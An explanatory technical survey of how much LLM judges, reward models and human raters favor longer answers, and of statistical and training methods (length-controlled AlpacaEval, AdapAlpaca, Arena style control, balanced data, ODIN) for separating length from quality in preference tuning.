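A judge may pick the longer of two answers because it is longer or because it covers more. Researchers can separate these reasons by pairing an answer with a copy padded with useless text, and a complete answer with a truncated copy. A judge that responds only to length will choose the longer version in both pairs, while one that responds to content will choose the complete answer over the truncated one but have no reason to prefer the padded one.

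*Judging the Judges* (April 2026) uses both tests. For the padding test, Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded 50 answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding new facts. The table gives the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so zero means no preference and +1 means the judge always chose the longer answer. For the truncation test, a program cut 25 answers averaging 485 words to about 40% of their length. The last column shows how often each judge chose the complete version.

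| | Padding, simple instructions | Padding, step-by-step reasoning | Complete answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | 100% |

All five judges recognized complete answers. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro also clearly favored padding. If they declared no ties, a score of +0.40 means they chose the longer answer 70% of the time. With 50 pairs, the standard error of each padding score is at most 0.14. The scores for GPT-4o and Claude under simple instructions are therefore indistinguishable from zero, so Claude's apparent preference for shorter answers may be chance.

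In 16 of the 50 pairs in the padding test, the answer that was meant to be expanded was shorter than the original. The analysis counts which answer was actually longer, so choosing the longer answer in those pairs meant choosing the original. The scores therefore measure preference for length reasonably well, but preference for filler less reliably.

Asking the judges to reason step by step before deciding did not reduce the preference for length in any of them. GPT-4o went from roughly neutral to favoring the longer answer by 0.26. More reasoning should have reduced the preference if LLM judges used length as a shortcut because they hadn't examined the answers closely. Perhaps a judge that looks for differences between two similar answers finds extra detail in the longer one and counts it as a strength. The judges also mostly favored longer answers under a third set of instructions, which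 had them score completeness and depth of reasoning, among other qualities.

Formatting affected the judges even more. Given the same content as plain prose and with headings, bullets and bold type, four of the five judges favored the formatted version by 0.40 to 0.76. Two human readers chose it only 57% of the time. Preference tuning often adds lists as well as words, as in the *AlpacaFarm* example about stress, so a win that seems due to length may be partly due to formatting.

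These tests ran between April and June 2025, and the judges in use at the end of 2026 are newer. The preference for length could be strong or absent depending on the judge, so the results don't support any single figure for the verbosity bias of LLM judges.

### More information or the appearance of effort

Hu and colleagues argue that length helps mainly because longer answers contain more information. They divide an answer's quality into desirability, which includes correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and information mass, the amount of information it contains. Only information mass depends on length, and it usually grows as answers get longer. They estimate information mass with a measure of entropy that does not increase when text merely repeats.

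In a test of this idea, GPT-4 compared its ordinary answers with versions altered in various ways. Answers repeated to triple their length, with no added information, won less than half the time. Answers filled with broad, unrelated details lost by a wide margin, even though their measured information was similar to that of the ordinary answers. Extra length alone therefore did not make GPT-4 prefer an answer.

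People and GPT-4 responded similarly when Hu and colleagues varied the amount of detail in answers. The figures are win rates against GPT-4's ordinary answers, which averaged 363 words.

| | Human judges | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Concise answers | 10.8% | 16.0% |
| Detailed answers | 61.6% | 65.8% |

Removing material hurt far more than adding material helped. This suggests that people value coverage, with smaller returns once the main points are there, and it is hard to explain as a simple preference for long text. People and GPT-4 sometimes disagreed. In one example, where the task was to decide whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 chose an analysis of hundreds of words, while people preferred a much shorter answer.

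Hu and colleagues' division into desirability and information mass is less informative than it may seem, because entropy cannot distinguish facts the user wanted from facts that fill space. They therefore have to count irrelevance as low desirability. Their experiments show that judges reject repetition and obvious digressions, but not how much of the preference for detailed answers comes from useful details.

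The other explanation is that labelers in a hurry take length as a sign of effort. This is plausible for the *AlpacaFarm* crowdworkers, who had little time to check facts. Dubois and colleagues spent about $3,000 on 10,000 comparisons and paid a median of $21 an hour, which works out to roughly 50 seconds per comparison. The *WebGPT* labelers took about ten minutes per comparison and chose the longer answer less often, 55.7% of the time compared with 62% in *AlpacaFarm*.

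Time pressure could explain this difference, but the two groups also had different tasks, instructions and answers to compare. The Indian study doesn't fit the pattern well. Its evaluators spent about five minutes on each item and had to record a spoken reason for each choice between two answers, yet they still favored longer answers slightly more than GPT-4 did. Watts and colleagues looked through some of the verdicts and found that people tended to like good formatting, colloquial language and explanations with examples. Examples make an answer longer, so a careful reader who wants them will often choose the longer answer.

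The evidence that people value the content of longer answers is stronger, because Hu and colleagues varied the level of detail and asked people to choose. Support for the effort explanation is indirect. The padding test shows that some LLM judges favor length even when it adds no new facts, but tired crowdworkers may not judge the same way. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would give people padded and unpadded versions of the same answers with randomly assigned time limits. If hurried labelers use length as a shortcut, they should choose the padded version more often as the time limit gets shorter.

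## Comparing answers of equal length

Even if a judge prefers longer answers, researchers still have to measure how much of a tuned model's gain came from writing more. They have tried grouping answers by length, matching each answer with a reference of similar length, and estimating the effect of length so that they can subtract it. Their estimates of the share of the gain due to length range from 16% to 98%.

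### Grouping answers by length

Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers of the SFT model and the PPO model into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the average rewards within each bucket. They call the result the non-length reward gain:

NRG = Σ_b w_b · (R_PPO,b − R_SFT,b),

where R_PPO,b and R_SFT,b are the two models' average rewards in bucket b, and w_b is that bucket's share of all the answers from both models.

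Suppose there are only two buckets, and each model writes 100 answers.

| | Short answers | Long answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 80, averaging 0 | 20, averaging 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Tuned model | 20, averaging 0.1 | 80, averaging 1.1 | 0.90 |

The tuned model's total gain is 0.70 points. Within each length bucket, it leads by only 0.10, so 0.10 of the gain, or 14%, is not due to length. The other 0.60 arises because the tuned model writes 60 more long answers per hundred, and long answers score about one point higher than short ones.

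These are the real results, from the same models as the longest-of-8 experiments:

| | *WebGPT* | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward gain from PPO | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Same share with a stronger KL penalty | 15% | 57% | 19% |

Longer answers account for almost all of the extra reward on WebGPT, nearly three quarters on RLCD and slightly less than half on Stack Exchange. The Stack Exchange share is lower partly because the length limit left little room for PPO to increase reward by lengthening answers.

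The percentages are imprecise, because the average rewards that Singhal and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper imply total gains of 0.70, 0.69 and 1.10, not 0.82, 0.89 and 0.94. For the *WebGPT* run with the stronger penalty, those averages imply a gain of 0.39 instead of 0.20, which would cut the non-length share from 15% to about 8%.

Stratification also works only when both models have answers in the same length buckets, which was rare on *WebGPT* and Stack Exchange. Singhal and colleagues therefore added the runs with triple the KL penalty to try to keep the trained model's answers closer in length to the SFT model's. On *WebGPT*, the average length fell from 230 tokens to 120, close to the SFT model's 100. On Stack Exchange, it fell only from 257 to 250, so the 57% is based on about as little overlap as the 53%.

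Answers in the same bucket may also come from different prompts. For example, half the prompts might be simple and half complex. The SFT model might write 50 tokens on simple prompts and 150 on complex ones, while the tuned model writes 150 and 250. The models' answer lengths then overlap only at 150 tokens, so that bucket compares the SFT model's answers to complex prompts with the tuned model's answers to simple ones. If answers to simple prompts score one point higher regardless of the model, the bucket shows a one-point gain that doesn't come from tuning.

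A more basic problem with the share claim is that it concerns a judge's verdicts, while non-length reward gain is calculated from the reward model's scores. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, PPO's lead of 0.89 on Stack Exchange would mean winning about 71% of comparisons if the lead were the same on every prompt. The simulated annotators preferred PPO in 58%. The non-length part of the lead, 0.48, would alone predict 62%, which is still more than PPO actually won. A share of the reward gain therefore can't be used as a share of the judged gain.

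Ordinary PPO and length-only PPO happened to write answers of almost equal length on RLCD (94 and 98 tokens) and Stack Exchange (257 and 252), which is the closest these experiments come to an equal-length comparison. Ordinary PPO won 52% and 57% of the direct comparisons, so it showed a clear advantage beyond length only on Stack Exchange, where the non-length share of reward was also highest. But both models had been trained with PPO, and testing what share of the gains comes from length requires a comparison with the SFT model.

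### Matching answers with references of similar length

Hu and colleagues changed AlpacaEval's reference answers instead. For their version, AdapAlpaca, they had GPT-4 write five answers to each prompt, one each of 0–200, 200–400, 400–600, 600–800 and 800–1,000 words. The judge, also GPT-4, compares each test answer with the reference in the same length range.

They used it on TÜLU 2, a family of open chat models. The Allen Institute for AI released versions of these models from before and after DPO, and the table gives results for both.

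| | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 204 → 283 | 193 → 277 | 184 → 267 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 3.60% → 8.33% | 4.35% → 10.82% | 7.34% → 15.67% |
| Gain in points | 4.73 | 6.47 | 8.33 |
| AdapAlpaca win rate | 5.84% → 9.04% | 8.07% → 13.17% | 10.94% → 17.90% |
| Gain in points | 3.20 | 5.10 | 6.96 |
| Share of the gain lost | 32% | 21% | 16% |

Matching removed between a sixth and a third of the gain, well short of the half that the share claim requires. However, these win rates are against GPT-4, which beat all six models easily, so they are close to zero, where percentage points are a poor measure of improvement. Going from 3.6% to 8.3% more than doubles a model's wins, a much larger improvement than gaining the same number of points from 50% to 54.7%.

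The share claim concerns the tuned model's win rate against its own SFT model, which the Bradley–Terry formula can estimate from these figures. A win rate p against a common reference corresponds to a lead of ln(p/(1 − p)). For the 7B models on AlpacaEval, the leads are −3.29 before DPO and −2.40 after it. The difference of 0.89 implies that the DPO model would beat the SFT model in 71% of comparisons. The same calculation for the other results gives:

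| | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied win rate of DPO over SFT, ordinary references | 71% | 73% | 70% |
| Implied win rate, matched references | 62% | 63% | 64% |
| Share of the gain over 50% lost | 45% | 41% | 31% |

The share due to length is now considerably larger, though still below half at every size. This estimate is rough, since the Bradley–Terry prediction was off by eight points for one of Singhal and colleagues' direct comparisons. The sampling error is also large. If the win rates are treated as independent, each gain in the first table has a standard error of 1.2 to 1.7 points, so the drop of about 1.4 points at any one size could be chance. However, the drop appears at all three sizes.

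A comparison with prompting suggests that DPO did more than add detail. GPT-4's detailed answers won 65.8% of comparisons with its ordinary answers, but only 55.4% against references of matching length. Matching the length removed about two thirds of the gain from prompting, compared with 31% to 45% of the gain from DPO.

AdapAlpaca's ranges are wide, so an answer can still be much shorter or longer than the reference it is matched with. For example, a 210-word answer may be compared with a 390-word one. This matters for TÜLU 2 because its SFT answers average close to 200 words, which is the boundary between two ranges. The method also assumes that GPT-4 writes equally well at every length, though Hu and colleagues acknowledge that holding an answer to a given length may change its quality. If GPT-4 pads its answers to reach 400 words, the longer references are easier to beat, and the results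 overstate how good the DPO models are, because they were compared with more of these references.

### Regression on human verdicts

Stiennon and colleagues made the earliest of these adjustments, and theirs is the most relevant to the share claim because people judged the summaries. They fitted a logistic regression to predict which of two summaries a labeler will prefer, using which models wrote the summaries and the logarithm of the summaries' length ratio. Setting that logarithm to zero gives the predicted preference between equally long summaries.

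After this adjustment, people still preferred the tuned 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time, down about five percentage points. The tuned model also did better at every summary length the team compared. Length explained about a third of the gap between the tuned model and the SFT model, so the share claim is false in this case.

The task limited Reddit summaries to 48 tokens, so their length could not vary much. This made the models easier to compare and left less room for length to matter than in open-ended chat. Labelers' preference for length was also mild. They preferred the longer of two summaries from the SFT model 57% of the time.

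The same paper's results on news articles show how much the answer depends on the statistical model. Labelers rated each summary from 1 to 7, and Stiennon and colleagues estimated how much the rating rose with every 100 extra characters, separately for each model's summaries.

| | Average length | Average rating | Rise per 100 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, 6.7B | 127 characters | 4.41 | 0.38 |
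| Tuned model, 6.7B | 175 characters | 5.25 | 0.87 |

The tuned model scores 0.84 points higher than the SFT model, and its summaries are 48 characters longer. Shortening them to the SFT model's length would lower the tuned model's score by 0.42 points, going by its own slope of score against length, so length would explain 50% of the lead. If the SFT model's summaries were lengthened instead, its slope implies a gain of 0.18 points, or 22% of the lead. For the 1.3-billion-parameter models, the two figures are 60% and 32%. A regression with a single length coefficient gives one figure in between, which doesn't show that the result depends on which model's summaries are adjusted.

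*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a follow-up project at OpenAI, controlled for length through its instructions to labelers. They treated each summary's length as its budget and chose the summary that used its budget better. Length then had no significant effect on their choices, so the team did not need to adjust for it. This approach avoids extrapolation, but it depends on labelers being able to imagine the budget and ignore the extra material.

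### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, applied regression to an LLM judge. They model the probability that model m beats the baseline b on prompt x as

σ[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x].

The first term is the difference in general ability between the two models. In the second, Δ is the difference in length between the answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on model m. The function tanh levels off at 1, so extra length matters less as the difference grows. The third term accounts for the difficulty of the prompt, γ_x, which can affect the two models differently.

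After fitting the model, they set the length term to zero and average the resulting win probability over all 805 prompts. Suppose two models are equally good and φ is 1. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's wins with probability σ(0.76), or 68%, and an answer three standard deviations longer wins 73% of the time. The length-controlled win rate is 50% in both cases.

Length control makes it much harder to raise a score by asking for longer answers. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons against the baseline, its own ordinary answers, when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. With length control, the figures were 41.9% and 51.6%.

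To validate the correction, the team compared the ranking of 38 models with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The correction raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, though with so few models the improvement falls just short of conventional significance (p = 0.07). Agreement with the Arena also doesn't prove that the correction isolates quality, since Arena voters like long answers too. A more cautious reading is that the uncorrected judge favored length more than the voters did, and that the correction removed roughly that difference.

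Hu and colleagues object that the regression disagrees with people. On GPT-4's concise and detailed answers and one further set, its estimates were up to 24 points away from the human win rates. But the people were comparing answers of unequal length, and the regression estimates what would happen at equal length. It is fairer to set it beside the human verdicts that Hu and colleagues collected with matched references:

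| Instruction to GPT-4 | People, ordinary references | Length-controlled estimate | People, matched references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

Measured against the last column, the largest error falls from 24 points to under 10. The regression still seems to subtract too much from the third set of answers, whose instruction asked for relevance and logic as well as detail. As a rough benchmark from the human verdicts, matching the references removed about half of the advantage that detailed answers had with people.

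Applying the method to the share claim requires scores for a model before and after preference tuning. The paper's leaderboard lists few such pairs, but the open models trained with RLHF dropped the most places when length was controlled for. The leaderboard also includes a selection method, best-of-16, applied to Samba-CoE. It raised the ordinary win rate from 21.8% to 27.0% and the length-controlled win rate from 27.6% to 31.5%, so the length-controlled gain was three quarters of the ordinary one.

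### Length control in the Arena rankings

Chatbot Arena's operators adopted a similar correction for human votes in August 2024. The ordinary ranking scores each model with a Bradley–Terry regression. According to LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the corrected version adds the answers' length and their numbers of headers, lists and bold passages to that regression. Each feature enters as (A − B)/(A + B), where A and B are its values for the two answers, and is then rescaled to make the coefficients comparable. A 20-token gap therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

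Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the rescaling puts every feature in standard deviations, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins about 56% of votes between otherwise equal models. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. That coefficient evidently included some of the effect of length, and in a regression without formatting, the coefficient for length would include some of the effect of lists.

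The correction moved several models a long way. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th place and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The top two models kept their places. The developers of Arena-Hard, a separate benchmark in which an LLM judge replaces the voters, took over the same method. Chatbot Arena later added emoji and the emotional tone of answers to its controls, as Chen, Chiang and colleagues describe in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

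Arena's regression uses one length coefficient for all models, whereas AlpacaEval's uses one for each. The shared coefficient is more stable because it draws on votes between many pairs of models, including pairs in which the better model wrote less. But it assumes that extra length has the same effect for every model, and the news summaries above are a counterexample. Neither ranking can show how much of the gain from preference tuning comes from length, because both compare finished assistants with each other rather than with their SFT versions.

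### When the lengths barely overlap

A regression gives an estimate even when the data contain almost no equally long pairs. Suppose a tuned model's answers are two to four standard deviations longer than the baseline's on every prompt. The tanh term is then nearly constant, between 0.96 and 1.00, and the regression cannot distinguish a judge who likes length from a model that is better. Dubois and colleagues add a weak penalty on φ, which leads the fit to attribute the judge's preference to the model's ability first, so their method would tend to understate the effect of length here.

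The penalty is meant to prevent a form of cheating. Someone could cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and leave intact only those that are clearly better than the baseline's and about as long. The truncated answers lose, but the regression attributes their losses to length and predicts the equal-length result from the few good answers left. Without the penalty, this method produced a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%, when the true win rate was 3.7%. With the penalty, the length-controlled rate was still 12.2%.

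Stratified win rates are even more fragile. One version averages two win rates, one for prompts where the model wrote more than the baseline and one for prompts where it wrote less. If a model writes more on 95% of 805 prompts, half of its score depends on the remaining 40, where the win rate has a standard error of about eight points. In the cheating test, this measure rose by 40.8 points.

Length adjustments can also mislead when they assume the wrong shape for the length effect. AlpacaEval's and Arena's formulas both assume that extra length either always helps an answer or always hurts it. If a judge prefers moderate length to either extreme, the length coefficient could be near zero, and the adjustment would then remove almost none of the length effect. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) raise the same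 objection to methods that remove only the linear correlation between reward and length. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* avoids assuming a shape by estimating the average reward separately around each length.

### Length as a consequence of training

Observational studies usually control for things that differed before the treatment, such as patients' age, but preference tuning itself changes the length of answers. Tuning affects verdicts through length and also through accuracy, tone and coverage, some of which also change length. Holding length fixed therefore removes every improvement that works through it, whether or not the extra words were useful.

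A model asked for the causes of a disease might name three in 60 tokens before tuning and five in 100 afterwards. The judge would prefer the second answer because of the two additional causes. At equal length, the tuned model could name only three causes, so its advantage would vanish, and all three statistical controls would attribute the gain to length. In Stiennon and colleagues' work, the tuned models improved most in coverage of the original post, so some of the third of the gain that their regression attributes to length was probably better coverage.

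Dubois and colleagues explicitly treat length as a mediator, meaning a step on the path from the model to the verdict. They estimate a controlled direct effect, which is the difference there would be between the models if length were held constant. This is a reasonable quantity for a leaderboard meant to discourage padding, but it doesn't estimate how much of the gain was undeserved.

The error can also go the other way. If tuning teaches a model to pad, its 150-token answers hold less information than the SFT model's. The tuned model may then lose at equal length while winning overall, which would put the share due to length above 100%.

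The comparison is also harder when the cause of an answer's length improves the answer. LMSYS gives the example of a model that writes out its working on a reasoning question, which makes the answer longer and more likely to be right. The regression then attributes part of that improvement to length. Arena still describes its extended analysis as observational. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting.

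Some evidence suggests that much of what length adds to a reward model's scores is error. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* subtracts from each answer's score the average for answers of similar length. Across 33 reward models, this improved results by an average of 3.11 points on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two answers. If length mostly carried useful information, subtracting its effect should have made the reward models worse. However, this result applies to RewardBench's answer pairs, not to comparisons between a tuned model's answers and those of its SFT model.

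A more direct approach is to edit the answers. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to rewrite each answer, changing one attribute. A rewrite usually changes other things too, such as fixing typos, so comparing its reward with the original's would include the effects of those changes. The model therefore rewrites the answer a second time to reverse the change in the attribute. To measure the effect of length on a long answer, one would shorten it, lengthen the short version, and compare the rewards of the two rewrites. Both have had typos fixed, so the effect of fixing them cancels.

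The side effects cancel only if they are the same in both directions. That is plausible for typos but less so for length, because shortening an answer tends to remove its least important points, and lengthening it again means inventing new ones. The instruction also has to specify what the extra words should contain, because adding filler and adding relevant facts are different treatments. Reber and colleagues accept that the wording of the instruction partly defines the attribute. To test the share claim, one could have a language model condense the tuned model's answers to the SFT model's length without dropping any facts, then have people judge the results. If the condensed answers kept most of the gain, the extra words contributed little to it.

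### Why the shares differ so much

The table lists the main estimates next to the growth in answer length. For TÜLU 2, it uses the implied comparison with the SFT model.

| | Growth in length | Measure of the gain | Share due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WebGPT*, PPO | 130% | reward | 98% |
| RLCD, PPO | 59% | reward | 73% |
| Stack Exchange, PPO | 27% | reward | 47% |
| TÜLU 2 7B, DPO | 39% | LLM judge | 45% |
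| TÜLU 2 13B, DPO | 44% | LLM judge | 41% |
| TÜLU 2 70B, DPO | 45% | LLM judge | 31% |
| Reddit summaries, PPO | limited by the task | people | about 33% |

Both of the shares above one half are shares of a gain in reward. If a reward model has learned little besides length, length will account for most of the gain it measures. A judge who cares less about length may see other improvements in the same answers, or none. Across Singhal and colleagues' three settings, the share due to length rose with the correlation between reward and length, which was weakest on Stack Exchange and strongest on *WebGPT*.

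Those three shares rise with the growth in length as well. We would expect this even if every judge and reward model valued length equally, because a model that hardly lengthens its answers can't owe much of its gain to length. Three settings are too few to separate the two explanations. Changing the token limit or the strength of the KL penalty would change the share without changing the labelers' preferences, so no single percentage can describe preference tuning in general. Training methods that hold length down also show this. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, models trained with such a method kept 98% to 102% of the quality gain in answers about 30% shorter.

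The share claim, defined here in terms of verdicts, fails in both cases with judged results. The evidence against it is clear for the Reddit summaries but weaker for TÜLU 2, where the estimate for the smallest model is close to one half and the sampling error is large. The judged share is still unknown for the *WebGPT* and RLCD models that prompted the suspicion. Singhal and colleagues collected 500 verdicts in each setting, and adding a length term to a regression on those verdicts would give an estimate. It would be most reliable for RLCD, where the two models' lengths overlap more than in the other settings.

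## Training with the incentive for length removed

Statistical adjustment estimates how a tuned model would compare at equal length, but the model was still trained on a reward that favored longer answers. Researchers can also correct the preference data, the reward model or the loss so that longer answers get little or no extra reward, then train again from the same starting model. If the new model beats the SFT model with answers no longer than the SFT model's, it must have learned something besides length from the labels.

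A failure to improve would be harder to interpret, because a reward that ignores length may also ignore useful content that takes more words, or the corrected reward model may just be worse. Even a success does not settle what share of the ordinary tuned model's gains comes from length, because the experiment trains a different model.

The relevant comparison is between the corrected model and the SFT model at similar length. Most researchers compare the corrected model with the uncorrected tuned model, because they want to know how much the correction reduces performance. If the SFT model was also compared with the uncorrected model, the Bradley–Terry formula can still give a rough estimate of the corrected model's win rate against the SFT model.

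### Restraining PPO

Singhal and colleagues first left the reward model alone and changed PPO in four ways. They tripled the KL penalty, from 0.04 to 0.12. They replaced answers above a length threshold with others from the same batch, so that no update encouraged the long ones. They rescaled rewards by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation σ, a common way to stabilize training. Finally, they added a length penalty:

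R′ = R + (1 − len(y)/N) · σ,

where N is a length they did not want answers to exceed. An answer of N tokens keeps its original reward, and one half as long gains half a standard deviation.

The table gives average lengths and win rates against ordinary PPO. "Failed" means that the reward did not rise during training.

| | *WebGPT* | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 100 tokens, 42% | 203 tokens, 42% | 59 tokens, 37% |
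| Ordinary PPO | 230 tokens | 257 tokens | 94 tokens |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120 tokens, 45% | 250 tokens, 45% | 97 tokens, 43% |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72 tokens, 44% |
| Long answers replaced | 127 tokens, 48% | failed | failed |
| Rescaled reward | 128 tokens, 49% | 249 tokens, 46% | 82 tokens, 41% |

Every successful run still produced longer answers than the SFT model. The run with a length penalty on RLCD came fairly close to the SFT model's length, adding 13 tokens compared with 35 for ordinary PPO. Its 44% win rate against ordinary PPO implies a win rate of about 57% against the SFT model. Ordinary PPO won 63% against the SFT model, so the penalized run kept roughly half of the gain over an even 50%.

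The results look better on *WebGPT*, where two of the runs nearly tied with ordinary PPO while adding fewer than 30 tokens to its 130. Most of ordinary PPO's extra text was therefore unnecessary. But length-only PPO, which uses no preference labels, also won 48% of comparisons with ordinary PPO on these questions, with answers of 118 tokens, so the near-ties don't show that the model learned anything from the reward model beyond a modest increase in length.

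### Changing the preference data

Singhal and colleagues had more success changing the training data. First, they balanced the dataset by grouping pairs by length difference in steps of ten tokens and dropping pairs until the preferred answer was longer as often as it was shorter, at every size of difference. Second, they tried random pairing, adding pairs in which a rejected answer to the right prompt is labeled better than a preferred answer to some other prompt. This trains the reward model to favor relevant answers. Third, they trained on low-confidence pairs, as described earlier.

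The win rates are again against ordinary PPO.

| | *WebGPT* | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced data | no PPO result | 148 tokens, 57% | 82 tokens, 44% |
| Random pairing | 139 tokens, 49% | 256 tokens, 58% | 112 tokens, 44% |
| Low-confidence pairs | 141 tokens, 44% | 244 tokens, 44% | 97 tokens, 50% |

Balanced data on Stack Exchange gave the clearest evidence that length doesn't explain all the gains. The resulting model's answers averaged 148 tokens, 27% shorter than the SFT model's and 42% shorter than ordinary PPO's, yet they beat ordinary PPO's in 57% of comparisons. The SFT model's answers beat ordinary PPO's in 42%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these figures imply that the balanced model would beat the SFT model about 65% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. The formula missed one direct comparison on this dataset by eight points, but an error of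 that size would still leave the balanced model ahead of the SFT model.

The limit of 256 tokens per answer may have helped, since it cut off many of ordinary PPO's answers but left room for a 148-token answer to finish. But avoiding the cutoff can't be the only way to beat ordinary PPO, because the model trained with random pairing also averaged 256 tokens and won 58%. The general benefits of PPO can't explain the lead either, since both models had them. The result rests on a single training run and simulated annotators.

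The reward model behind this success predicted the labels less accurately, with accuracy on held-out pairs falling from 70% to 61.9%. The correlation of its scores with length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. Some of the accuracy was lost because the reward model no longer used length, which does predict upvotes, but dropping that cue also made it better for training the language model.

Length-only PPO had also matched ordinary PPO on Stack Exchange, with a 59% win rate against the SFT model. The usual gain could therefore be produced by rewarding length alone or by using a reward with its bias towards length removed. So even if length-only training matches RLHF, the preference data may contain other information that could have produced an equally large gain.

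The failures on the other two datasets provide only limited evidence. On RLCD, balancing barely reduced the reward model's preference for length, so PPO training still rewarded longer outputs. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model reached an accuracy of only 52.6%, little better than guessing, and Singhal and colleagues report no PPO result for it. Either the human labels reflected almost no preference besides length, or this reward model could not learn the other preferences.

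Later work favors the second explanation. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) balanced the *WebGPT* data in the same way but built its reward model on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model without preference training. The reward model's accuracy was 59.1% with balancing and 62.2% without it.

### Separating length from quality in the reward model

Balancing throws away data. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, keep all the pairs and give the reward model two outputs, a quality score r_Q and a length score r_L. During training, the sum of the two scores has to predict which answer people preferred:

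−log σ(r_Q(x, y_w) + r_L(x, y_w) − r_Q(x, y_l) − r_L(x, y_l)).

A second term in the loss pushes the two scores apart:

|ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length),

where ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers. The term is smallest when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score has a perfect one. A third term, |W_Q · W_L|, discourages the final layers that produce the scores from using the same internal features. The length score thus absorbs whatever length can explain about the labels, and the quality score has to explain the rest. Before reinforcement learning begins, the team discards the length score.

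This reward model was trained on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written and rated by people. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

However, the reward model still tended to score the longer answer in a pair higher. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. The corrected reward model matched their choice in 82.4% of those pairs, but in only 45.4% of the pairs in which they preferred the shorter answer. It must therefore have scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of all pairs, down from 78% for the ordinary reward model but still more often than people preferred it. The correlation penalty can fail to detect this tendency because it is calculated across answers to many prompts, separately for preferred and rejected answers, and so never compares the two answers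 in a pair.

*ODIN* does make the right comparison for the trained models, because it compares their scores at the same average answer length. The experiments started from Vicuna-7B, whose answers averaged 220 tokens, and trained it using PPO and a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, each with many different settings. GPT-4 compared each resulting model's answers with Vicuna's on 300 prompts, and the paper plots the best score at each average length. From 210 tokens upwards, the best models trained with the two-part reward model scored higher than the best trained with an ordinary one.

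The paper gives these main scores only in plots. Its "win score" equals 50 plus the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, so a score of 60 corresponds to an ordinary win rate of 55%. Picking the best runs on the same prompts used to report the results inflates every method's scores. But the search was larger for the ordinary reward models, so this selection probably did not create *ODIN*'s lead.

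In a smaller test, eight students compared answers from models matched for length at about 220, 238 and 265 tokens. They preferred the *ODIN* models at all three lengths, but the comparison was with a model trained with an ordinary reward and a length penalty, not with the SFT model.

Bu and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B with PPO on the *WebGPT* preferences, using several kinds of reward model, and had GPT-4o compare each resulting model with the ordinary PPO model. The win rates below count each tie as half a win.

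| | Average length | Win rate against ordinary PPO |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 198 tokens | 33% |
| Ordinary PPO | 261 tokens | — |
| PPO, balanced data | 125 tokens | 40% |
| PPO, *ODIN* reward | 206 tokens | 48.5% |
| PPO, adaptive reward | 228 tokens | 54.5% |

With the *ODIN* reward, answers were only 4% longer than the SFT model's, and the implied win rate against the SFT model was 66%, compared with 67% for ordinary PPO. Removing almost all of the added length therefore lowered the win rate by about one point. This matters because the preferences came from *WebGPT*, the dataset on which length explained 98% of the reward gain in Singhal and colleagues' experiments. Here, with a different starting model and judge, training on the same preferences produced a substantial gain at almost the original length.

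Removing the incentive hurt performance on some questions. The *ODIN* model beat ordinary PPO on 43% of the questions where people had preferred the longer of two answers, and on 54% of the rest. Bu and colleagues therefore restore part of the length score, using the reward r_Q(x, y) + w(x) · r_L(x, y). The weight w(x) depends on the prompt, so the reward can favor length more for a request to explain a hard subject simply than for a question with a short factual answer. The resulting model, listed as "adaptive" in the table, won 55% on the questions where people had preferred the longer answer and 54% on the rest.

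Li and colleagues address the weakness in *ODIN*'s penalty by working with pairs directly. A small classifier looks at the difference between the reward model's internal representations of two answers and tries to tell which answer is longer. The reward model learns to rank the pair correctly while making the classifier's guesses as uninformative as possible. In the notation of information theory, it maximizes

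I(verdict; prompt and answers) − λ · I(verdict; which answer is longer),

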